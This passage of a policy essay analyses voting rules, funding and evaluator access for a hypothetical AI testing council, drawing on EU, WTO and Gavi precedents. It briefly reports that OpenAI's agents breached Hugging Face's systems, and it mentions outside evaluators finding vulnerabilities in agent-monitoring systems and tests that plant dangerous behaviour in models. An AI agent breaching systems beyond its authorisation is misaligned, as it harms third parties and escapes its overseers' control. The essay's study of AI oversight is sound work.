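| None | 16.3% | 3.1% | 52.8% |
| One | 34.8% | 8.4% | 65.2% |
| Two | 65.7% | 21.6% | 78.4% |

Under a simple majority, one member whose loyalties have changed without anyone noticing more than doubles the risk. Two such members raise it back to 65.7 per cent, the same as for the council when A and B could vote on A's model. A four-vote threshold gives the board some protection against these members but, as higher thresholds usually do, also blocks more safe models.

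Nguyen and colleagues doubt that rules about board seats can solve the problem. They would split the work into three functions and separate their finances from the outset:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry should pay for them.
- Infrastructure consists of the shared tools that make results comparable. Developers should pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons.
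- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest should do it, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil-rights group.

Developers would then have no financial influence over what counts as a pass, which is probably the most valuable part of the plan. Keeping their money out of testing as well would be hard. Suppose the example council spends 10 per cent of its budget on specifications, 60 on infrastructure and 30 on evaluation. A and B contribute 70 per cent, which covers the infrastructure and leaves 10. G, U and C contribute 30, which covers the specifications and leaves 20 for evaluation. A third of the money for testing would still come from the developers, unless G paid more or the council tested less.

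The plan also leaves open who would choose the people who write the specifications. Nguyen and colleagues want a small coalition to draft the blueprint, including a defence research institution, a civil-society group and a neutral convener. They argue that industry cannot supply the convener. They also want reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, but do not explain how the group would settle disagreements.

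### Self-regulation or a statutory agency

Speed is a strong argument for self-regulation. Tests go out of date quickly, and Hassabis suggests revising them every quarter at first, which is faster than a legislature can work. Yoshino and Lemos think legislation is necessary but insufficient, and observe that by the time lawmakers have dealt with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next. The companies also employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

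A private body may also be safer from political interference. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. Events in June 2026 support this view. The administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, Axios reports, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Published tests and a standing board would have been more predictable.

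The main case for a statutory agency, one that a legislature creates and gives legal powers, is that it could require unwilling companies to take part. A private authority cannot make Meta submit a model, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models. Steele (2026) allows self-regulators a narrow role but argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that they cannot replace public oversight. In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union similarly called for binding government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust in AI*.

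The statutory side can cite a recent dispute in finance over a database similar to a shared AI database. The Consolidated Audit Trail records trading in American securities and is jointly owned by 29 self-regulators, including FINRA. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it and fund it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC still considered the database necessary but concluded that spreading control across 29 owners had made it difficult to administer. Annual operating costs at one point reached nearly $250 million. A council of five should be easier to run. But the SEC could propose a takeover only because it already had legal authority over the owners.

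American law currently gives an AI council little such support. In *United States*, Tam describes a largely voluntary federal approach, which includes a White House accord, and notes that proposals for mandatory audits and pre-release tests have not become law. Some states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

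The two approaches can also be combined, with a private board writing and updating the tests and a statute requiring developers to take them. Hassabis proposed roughly this for the later stage of his plan. It looks better than either approach alone, because the board could move quickly and developers could not opt out. It would still depend on the government to step in, as the SEC did in 1996, when the board became too friendly with the industry.

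### Money, models and staff

A statutory agency may depend on industry money too. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Authority that would license AI companies and manage federal testing, funded by the companies' charter fees. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the plan as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. A company that disliked a test result could not stop paying, because it would need its charter. Whether a payer can withdraw the money therefore seems to matter more than where the money comes from. The example council could get some of the same protection by having A and B pay several years' contributions in advance into a fund that only the board could spend.

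Funding and the freedom to publish do not help a board if A will not show it the models. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single multiyear agreement that covers both funding and access, including access to models that a company uses only internally. A charter could add that if A refuses access, the board by default announces the refusal and lists the model as untested.

Independent staff may be the hardest thing for a board to obtain, since so many experienced testers work for the developers. The Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, Kahn reports. A strict rule against past employment would exclude many of the best testers, while a loose one would fill the office with people who expect to return to the companies they judge. Nguyen and colleagues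 want evaluation to become a profession with its own stable careers, but that would take years. Until then, a board could hire former employees of A but bar them from voting on A's models for a fixed period, with substitutes voting in their place to avoid ties.

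## The case for different rules for different decisions

Members that disagree about voting rules may have different decisions in mind. A worries about being ordered to hand over details of an unreleased model, which nobody could undo, while C worries that a warning will come too late. Requiring unanimity would protect A from the order but could also stop the warning. A council could instead require wide agreement for costly or irreversible decisions and only a few votes for urgent or technical ones.

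The European Union already uses different voting rules for different decisions. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*, governments use a double majority by default, unanimity in a limited number of sensitive areas, and a simple majority mainly for procedural matters. Forethought found that the strictest rules in international organisations usually concern money, security or amendments.

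### How high to set the threshold

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, because it is hard to make decisions efficient while also protecting members' legitimate interests. As Forethought summarises their account, the choice depends partly on the trade-off that Buchanan and Tullock described, between decision costs and the losses from being outvoted, which Posner and Sykes call exploitation costs. It also depends on two features of the members:

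- Heterogeneity means that some members gain more from collective decisions than others, or lose more from bad ones.
- Discount factors measure how much members value the future. A patient member can accept losing a vote now if it expects to win others later.

Posner and Sykes predict lower thresholds where members are similar and patient. The example council's members are very different, which suggests a high threshold, but their differences matter more for some decisions than others. For example, all five members want much the same from a testing timetable, while A and C may want opposite things from a finding about A's model.

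*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an experimental study of how people choose voting thresholds, argues that the threshold should rise with the opponents' expected strength of feeling and fall with the supporters'. In a simple version, each of k supporters gains g and each of the other N − k members loses l. The members gain overall if k × g is greater than (N − k) × l, that is, if k/N is greater than l/(g + l).

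If each opponent loses as much as each supporter gains, a simple majority is enough. If each opponent loses three times what each supporter gains, the proposal needs more than three quarters of the members, which means four of the five. The test in which A and B would each lose 10 units and the others would each gain 2 would need more than five sixths, which means all five.

In the experiment, people adjusted their rules in the right direction but not far enough, which left minorities with too little protection and caused substantial losses overall. Founders might make the same mistake. But the formula counts only members' gains and losses. It could protect A's sales after a finding about A's model without accounting for harm to the model's users, so it is better suited to decisions about fees than to decisions about safety warnings.

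Posner and Sykes's own solution is quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and pay the square of the number they cast. Two votes cost four units and ten cost a hundred. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, members buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care. In the vote on the test above, A and B might each cast 10 votes against, and G, U and C might each cast 2 in favour, so the test would fail by 20 votes to 6. A single rule could handle both trivial and burdensome decisions. Posner and Sykes concede that quadratic voting may be too new or unusual to adopt soon. C could also hardly afford to outbid A on behalf of the public.

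### The double majority

The EU's double majority requires support from 55 per cent of member states, currently 15 of the 27 according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, and those states must represent 65 per cent of the population. The threshold for states stops a few large states from imposing a law on the rest, and the population threshold stops many small states from doing so. An abstention counts as a vote against.

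Another rule limits the power of the largest states by requiring at least four states to oppose a proposal to block it on population grounds. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, states that fall short of a blocking minority can still ask for a delay to allow more negotiation if they have at least 55 per cent of what they would need to block. On the population count, that is about 19 per cent of the EU's people.

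If the example council copied the EU's percentages but weighted votes by funding instead of population, it would need a similar safeguard, because any quota above 60 gives A a veto. The council could remove that veto by requiring opposition from at least two members to block a proposal, or by lowering the weighted requirement to more than half.

A double majority tries to settle an old conflict. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe rich states repeatedly demanding more power in international organisations because they contribute more money. They recommend a voting method that a Jewish community in Moravia used in the seventeenth century and compare it to a legislature with two houses. The International Seabed Authority divides some of its members into chambers for a similar purpose.

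### Reverse consensus

The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decides by consensus, so any of its 166 members can stop a proposal. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, also required consensus to adopt rulings in trade disputes, so a country that lost a case could block the ruling (Palmeter and Mavroidis 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*).

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) reversed the default by requiring members to adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless they decide by consensus to reject it or a party appeals. Any one member can block a rejection, including the party that won.

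Reverse consensus also applies to setting up a panel, except that the accused country can block the panel once. On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) reports that the panel will go ahead automatically if Brazil asks again on 17 December.

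The WTO's dispute process is weak at the appeal stage. The Appellate Body should have seven members, but governments appoint them by ordinary consensus, which has let the United States block appointments, and the body stopped functioning in 2019. Since an appeal suspends a ruling, a losing country can hold up the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's legal director has counted 25 such "appeals into the void".

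At the November meeting, Colombia proposed filling the vacancies on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. The United States accuses the Appellate Body of creating rights and obligations that were not in the agreements, and lists 56 examples. Whether or not that complaint is justified, reverse consensus probably made appointments matter more, because a government that cannot block a ruling has more reason to block the appointment of the people who make it.

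*In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) describes another way to get around reverse consensus. The United States refused to agree to the agenda of a meeting that was due to consider Venezuela's request for a panel, which stopped the meeting. A testing council that uses reverse consensus for its findings will also need defaults for appointments and agendas.

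When members can't agree, the default determines the outcome, even if nobody has brought a dispute. From 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. In March 2026 they failed to reach consensus and the agreement lapsed, as the Mail & Guardian reports, so governments that wanted the freedom to charge duties got it. Giving AI tests an expiry date carries the same risk, because if renewal needs unanimity, A can end a test it dislikes with a single no vote.

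### Gavi's board

Gavi, an international partnership that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, gives board seats to groups of similar organisations. Forethought lists five seats for developing countries, five for donor countries, and one each for civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes. The board seeks consensus and decides by majority vote if that fails.

Fixed seats keep a group from gaining votes by adding members. If the example council reserved two seats for developers, A and B could bring in ten friendly companies without gaining a vote, though they would have to share those seats with the newcomers. Founders would still have to agree on how many seats each group gets.

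Trying for consensus first gives a group with one seat a chance to persuade the others, while the option of a vote stops one objector from holding up the board. Gavi also handles some routine business by consent. According to its minutes (Gavi, 2025), members approved the previous meeting's minutes "by no objection", and the board had standing declarations of interest before it. Such declarations matter on a board that includes vaccine companies, as they would on a council that includes A and B.

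### Five decisions

The example council could use these rules, with the same funding weights as before:

| Decision | Rule | Default | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a test | Three members with more than 50 weighted votes | The old test stays for 60 days, then an outside panel chooses | A with B, G or U; any three members |
| Publish a result | Reverse consensus: all five must vote to withhold it | The result becomes public after 60 days | Only all five together |
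| Warn of an urgent danger | Any two members | The warning lasts 60 days unless four members withdraw it | Any four members |
| Raise fees | Three members with at least 67 weighted votes | Last year's fees continue, adjusted for inflation | A alone; B with any other member; G, U and C together |
| Amend the charter | Four members, or all five for a few protected clauses | The old charter stays | Any two members, or any one for protected clauses |

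A and B can together block new tests, higher fees and charter amendments, but not a warning or the publication of a result. This seems a fair exchange, because the developers can protect their money and staff but can't stop the others from speaking out when silence could endanger the public.

A test needs a double majority because developers bear much of its cost, while other people bear much of the risk if there is no test. Neither developer can block a test alone. The same rule should apply to renewing a test, so that A cannot end one by itself.

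Reverse consensus suits test results because A cannot hide a bad one on its own, even if it doesn't recuse itself. But a result can be wrong, so A should be able to use the 60 days to request a second test and write a reply. Some details, such as a working method for making a weapon, could be dangerous to publish and could not be taken back, so the council should keep them secret unless there are four votes to release them.

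An urgent warning should need fewer votes. The table shows the chance that the council issues a warning if each member is right 70 per cent of the time and judges independently. The last two columns assume that A and B always vote no.

| Votes needed | Warning about a dangerous model | False warning about a safe model | Dangerous model, A and B vote no | Safe model, A and B vote no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
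| 1 | 99.8% | 83.2% | 97.3% | 65.7% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 47.2% | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 2.7% |

If the developers protect each other, a simple majority misses about two thirds of dangerous models. A two-vote threshold catches most of them but also produces many false warnings. The warning should therefore go confidentially to the members and the relevant authorities, who can take precautions while U repeats the test. The warning lasts until the result is due to become public, and the two members that issued it can stop the others from withdrawing it early.

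A's veto over fees is easier to accept because A pays 40 per cent of any increase. The default keeps A from using that veto to close the facility. If the budget lapsed whenever members disagreed, A could threaten to shut down testing every year.

The charter's protected clauses would include the ban on ordering members to disclose a model's parameters and the rule for amending protected clauses. Amending them would require unanimity, because otherwise A could join on one set of terms and later be bound by terms it hadn't agreed to. Amending ordinary clauses takes only four votes, so one member can't block the correction of early mistakes in them.

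The four-fifths threshold for ordinary clauses will become harder to meet if the council grows. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the United States Constitution has become harder to amend partly because the bodies that vote on amendments have grown. If each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, at least four of five vote yes 18.8 per cent of the time, but at least eight of ten do so only 5.5 per cent of the time. The founders could schedule a review of the threshold for when membership doubles.

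### When the double majority deadlocks

Suppose the council's biology test has become too easy and G, U and C propose a harder one. A and B vote against it. Three of the five members support the test, but they hold only 30 of the 100 weighted votes, so it fails. A and B then propose a cheaper revision, which also fails because it has 70 weighted votes but the support of only two members.

If the old test stayed in place, A and B would have little reason to compromise, since they can accept an easy test. G, U and C need only one developer to change its mind, but B may not want to side against A when its own model is next. A falling threshold like Intelsat's could favour the other side just as strongly. If the weighted requirement dropped to 30 votes after 60 days, G, U and C would win by waiting.

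A better default may be to ask each side for a final version of the test and have three outside testers choose one without changing it. An extreme proposal would probably lose, so each side has a reason to moderate its own. A and B could still face a costly test they voted against, but the council could cap the cost of each test in the annual budget.

The members should appoint the testers before any dispute. The safeguards suggested for an independent board would work here too. Each appointment would need four votes, and an outsider would fill any seat still empty after 60 days. Otherwise A and B could keep the old test by blocking appointments, which is how the United States has kept the WTO's Appellate Body empty.

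### Disputes over categories

Separate rules give members a reason to dispute which rule applies. Suppose G and C want to tell other developers exactly how users can bypass the safeguards on A's model. They call this an urgent warning, which needs two votes. A calls it the release of dangerous details, which needs four. Both descriptions are reasonable, and whoever chooses between them may decide the result.

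The WTO has a similar problem with appointments. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, considers appointing its members a procedural matter and suggests that the WTO consider voting when someone abuses consensus to block such matters. The United States proposed more restraint on procedural issues in 2024, yet it kept blocking the appointments. A government that believes Appellate Body members have rewritten its obligations is unlikely to see their appointment as merely procedural.

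Someone must therefore decide which category a matter belongs to. Forethought reports that under Intelsat's permanent treaty, the chair of the board decided whether a matter was procedural or substantive, and overruling the chair took a two-thirds majority. This avoids endless argument about which voting rule applies, because the chair's ruling stands by default.

If the example council weighted votes by funding, A and B could overrule the chair with their 70 votes. If each member had one vote, a two-thirds majority would take four members, so neither the developers nor the three small members could overrule the chair alone. The chair should come from outside the council, and appointing one should also take four votes.

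Clear definitions would leave the chair less to decide. Intelsat's interim treaty listed the decisions that needed extra support. The Council of the EU raises the share of member states that must vote in favour from 55 to 72 per cent when a proposal comes from neither the European Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief. Members may dispute whether a proposal is important, but they can easily check who made it. A testing council could similarly base its categories on a proposal's cost, or on whether a document contains material from an agreed list.

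Some cases will still be unclear. While the chair considers them, the council should take the course it can most easily reverse. In the dispute between G and A, it could immediately warn other developers that a serious weakness exists but hold back the method until the chair rules.

Complicated rules also favour members with lawyers. A can pay a team to study the charter for loopholes, while C may have nobody to spare. The Mail & Guardian reports that the United States has filed 124 complaints at the WTO and the European Union 114, more than any other members. They also trade more than most, so legal resources are only part of the explanation. Small countries have their own reasons to distrust complicated rules. When some WTO members proposed "responsible" consensus, African, Caribbean and Pacific countries objected to any such qualification, according to Van den Bossche. They feared it could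 lead to a fundamental change in a system that protects them.

The example council can reduce this advantage by having only a few categories, requiring the chair to rule within days, and using the common budget to pay for a lawyer whom U and C can consult. If its charter needs dozens of categories, a simpler rule may work better, even if it is slightly wrong for some decisions.

Members can also use a veto over one decision to gain concessions on another. A could refuse every fee increase until the others dropped a test. Van den Bossche describes how India, because of unrelated grievances, blocked an investment agreement among 126 members from being added to the WTO's rules, although it would have placed no obligations on India. China has suggested that members blocking consensus should have to give clear and convincing reasons. That would expose some of this bargaining, but A could still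 say that it opposed the fee increase on its merits. Continuing last year's fees would give better protection, because the council could keep running its existing tests while A held out.

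## Should those who know most about AI testing have more say?

When the example council tests A's newest model, A understands the model better than any other member but also gains the most if it passes. Neither giving each member one vote nor weighting votes by money solves this problem. If the council gives A extra votes for its knowledge, A can use them to protect its sales, but if it doesn't, the council may lose much of the benefit of its best-informed member's opinion.

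### Votes in proportion to accuracy

In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much voting weight expertise should carry when people share an objective but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. The group is most likely to be right if it uses a weighted majority in which each member's weight is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that member's chance of being right. Shapley and Grofman derived the same formula in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*.

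The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the member is right. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If a member who is right 90 per cent of the time calls it dangerous, the odds of danger become nine to one. If a member who is right 60 per cent of the time then calls it safe, the odds fall by a factor of 1.5, to six to one. Independent judgments multiply the odds in this way, and multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

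Now suppose A votes honestly and is right 90 per cent of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.20 in natural logarithms. If the other four members are each right 60 per cent of the time, they have weights of 0.41 each and 1.62 together. A should therefore decide alone, even when all the others disagree with it. A simple majority with equal votes would be right only 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for A alone.

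If the other four are right 70 per cent of the time, their weights rise to 0.85 each, or 3.39 together. They can now outvote A, but only if all four agree, because any three of them have 2.54 against 3.05 for A and the fourth. This rule is right 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for equal votes. Once the other four are right more than 75 per cent of the time, equal votes are the best rule. Extra votes for experts help most when the other members are poor judges.

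The formula also depends on strong assumptions, which *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* lists: the members' abilities are known, their preferences are identical, they vote independently, and the two alternatives are symmetric. Suppose again that G and C copy U. The four other members then supply only two separate judgments, B's and U's, whose combined weight of 1.69 is less than A's 2.20. A should therefore decide alone again, although the other members' accuracy hasn't changed.

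### An expert with a product to sell

The least realistic assumption here is that all members have the same preferences. Suppose a five-member council gives each member one vote and needs three votes to block a model, and one member, A, always votes that its own model is safe. The other four are right 70 per cent of the time and judge independently. If A's model is dangerous, the council blocks it only if at least three of those four are right, which happens 65.2 per cent of the time. If A were impartial and as accurate as the others, the council would block it 83.7 per cent of the time.

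| A's conduct | Votes needed to block | Dangerous model blocked | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes impartially | 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Always votes "safe" | 3 of 5 | 65.2% | 8.4% |
| Recuses itself | 3 of 4 | 65.2% | 8.4% |
| Recuses itself | 2 of 4 | 91.6% | 34.8% |

Recusal changes nothing if the quota stays at three, because A would not have voted to block anyway. If two of the remaining four can block, the council catches far more dangerous models, but it also blocks about a third of the safe ones. When safe and dangerous models are equally common, the lower quota is better as long as releasing a dangerous model is worse than blocking a safe one. If only one model in ten is dangerous, the lower quota is better only if releasing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as blocking a safe one.

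Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special*, derived the best quota from the members' ability, the size of the group and any initial bias towards the status quo. Recusals make the group smaller, so a charter should specify a quota for each possible number of recusals.

B can distort the vote too, because it may want to delay a competitor. If A withdraws, two votes are enough to block a model, and B always votes to block, then a single mistake by G, U or C stops a safe model. The council would block 65.7 per cent of safe models this way. If B also withdraws and two of the remaining three can block, the council catches 78.4 per cent of dangerous models and blocks 21.6 per cent of safe ones. These error rates seem acceptable in exchange for keeping competitors out of the decision.

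Giving A extra votes for its expertise makes its bias much more harmful. With the weights of 2.20 and 0.85, the council catches 91.7 per cent of dangerous models if A is honest. If A always votes "safe", the council catches a dangerous model only when all four others are right, which happens 24.0 per cent of the time. A must vote honestly on at least 61 per cent of dangerous models for the weighted rule to catch more of them than the other four would alone with a quota of three. A might well do so on average, but it has the most reason to be dishonest about the models that would make it the most money.

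### Who can examine the models

People outside the AI developers also have expertise. An employee of METR, a non-profit testing organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Later in 2026, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Outsiders may be good judges when a developer gives them access to its systems.

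METR's early work shows that whether testing experts should have more say depends heavily on their access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, done under non-disclosure agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

By late 2026, both companies had offered outsiders considerably more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* set out METR's terms in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described arrangements with four assessors in November. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and on the long extracts from OpenAI's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

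| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can criticise |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
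| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run and its monitoring records | Its findings, after redaction |
| Apollo Research, a safety testing group, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce, a research laboratory, at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and selected models | Findings, except about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, at OpenAI | Models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

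Six METR employees have offices and computers at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, and if Anthropic removes something, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

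Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Banks cannot choose their examiners or send them away, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain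 how it limits the findings.

OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication, but it cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the assessments but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms. The objection is still sound, because different access makes the assessors' conclusions hard to compare. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

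Some redactions matter more than others. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing an open-weight model, OpenAI had it remove one reference to an unpublished draft, which didn't change METR's conclusions. Redactions had a larger effect on the study METR published in November 2026 of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Redactions limited the detail METR could give. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

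The prospect of losing access may influence evaluators even when nobody redacts anything. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood investigated. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that their planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps.

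METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator can therefore have an interest in a developer's goodwill even if it takes no money from the developer. On the example council, U might have the same problem if it depended on A for access.

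### A government tester without a model

A government institute can lose access to models even when the developer is willing to cooperate. Britain's AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In September 2026, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

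The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

By September 2025, OpenAI had already given AISI good access, including unreleased prototypes of safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Such access makes it easier to tell whether a safeguard works or testers just have not found an attack that defeats it.

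If G loses access to A's model and has to guess, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent and its ideal weight to zero. If G keeps an equal vote and three votes are needed to block a model, the council would catch 78.4 per cent of dangerous models instead of 83.7 per cent, assuming that the other members are impartial and right 70 per cent of the time.

### Using A's knowledge without giving A a vote

A can advise the council without voting. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush treat experts as consultants to a decision-maker, whose own preferences also affect the best rule. Suppose A explains its model to the other four members, raising their accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. If A doesn't vote and three votes are needed to block, the council would catch 81.9 per cent of dangerous models and block only 2.7 per cent of safe ones. If A voted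 impartially instead, the council would catch slightly more dangerous models but block far more safe ones.

But A could also mislead them with its advice. If their accuracy fell to 60 per cent instead, they would catch only 47.5 per cent of dangerous models, and the result would be worse still if they all made the same mistake. A should therefore give its advice in writing, with the underlying records, and U should have time to check it before the vote.

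Outside advice can also influence a developer. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. METR had no vote on the report but could publish its opinion. Advisers without a vote probably need that right for their advice to carry much weight.

Recusal doesn't stop A from training its model on questions it has seen. The council could address this with hidden tests, letting A comment on the general method and on retired questions while U keeps the current questions secret. The drawback is that A's engineers might have spotted a badly written question before the test. After the test, A should be able to challenge individual questions before an outside tester, and the council should replace any question A has seen.

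A charter can also replace one-off agreements with guaranteed access. The example council could specify which models, records and staff its testers may see, and for how long. It could adopt METR's practice of declaring whether redactions removed anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that redactions removed nothing important except where noted.

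These guarantees would bind A but not A's government. If that government ordered A to withhold a model from G, the council would need another approved tester in A's country. If there were none, the council could list the model as untested, as it would if A itself refused access.

### Paying for expertise

The council can also help its weaker members judge more accurately. In the earlier calculation with an honest A, improving the other four members' accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent raises the accuracy of a simple majority from 78.6 to 89.0 per cent. That is almost as accurate as letting A decide alone, and it depends much less on A's honesty. If A always votes "safe", the same improvement raises the share of dangerous models that the council catches from 47.5 to 65.2 per cent.

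METR's finances suggest that donors will pay for independent expertise on a useful scale. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026 and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office. A testing council could similarly lend specialists to C, or pay U to run an extra test that C chooses.

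Even with funding, however, developing good testers takes time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in return for a period of public service, which American intelligence agencies do to compete with private salaries. A developer might also worry that smaller organisations cannot keep its secrets. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Support for G, U and C should therefore cover security as well as salaries, or A will have a good reason to give them less access.

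### Measuring who is right

The case for giving experts more votes depends on how accurate each voter's judgments are, which nobody has measured well. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study what happens when a group must estimate its members' accuracy from data. A testing council would have little suitable data, because developers release few frontier models and the council may never learn whether a model it blocked was dangerous.

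A simple record of right and wrong votes could also mislead the council. Suppose nine models in ten are safe and A votes "safe" every time. A is right 90 per cent of the time, so the formula gives it a weight of 2.20, although its votes contain no information. The council must measure accuracy separately for safe and dangerous models.

Members could rate one another instead, but poor judges also tend to be poor at recognising good ones. In the model used in *Towards Group Learning* (2022), a judge with accuracy q rates an expert with accuracy p at qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time would rate an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time at only 58 per cent. Rivals would also have a reason to give one another low marks.

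A better measurement would use models whose faults are known. An outside team could plant dangerous behaviour in some models, leave others clean, remove the developers' names, and ask testers from every member to judge them independently. The council would record missed dangers, false alarms and how often testers made the same mistakes.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Distinguishing a tester who is right 90 per cent of the time from one who is right 70 per cent of the time takes about 60 judgments from each, with a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing 70 from 60 per cent takes about 350 from each. To measure both false alarms and missed dangers, the council would need that many safe models and that many dangerous ones. It could reduce the cost by using small models, though testers' accuracy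 on these might not carry over to frontier models.

The trial should also vary access. Some of U's testers would see only a model's answers, while others would see everything A's own staff see. If U's testers did as well as A's once they had the same access, the council should give them that access and keep the division of votes unchanged. If A's testers still did much better, the council would have good reason to rely on their advice about B's models. It would then need to repeat the trial with the developers' names attached, to learn whether A's staff become more lenient when they know a model is their own.

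## Would powerful members leave if they could be outvoted?

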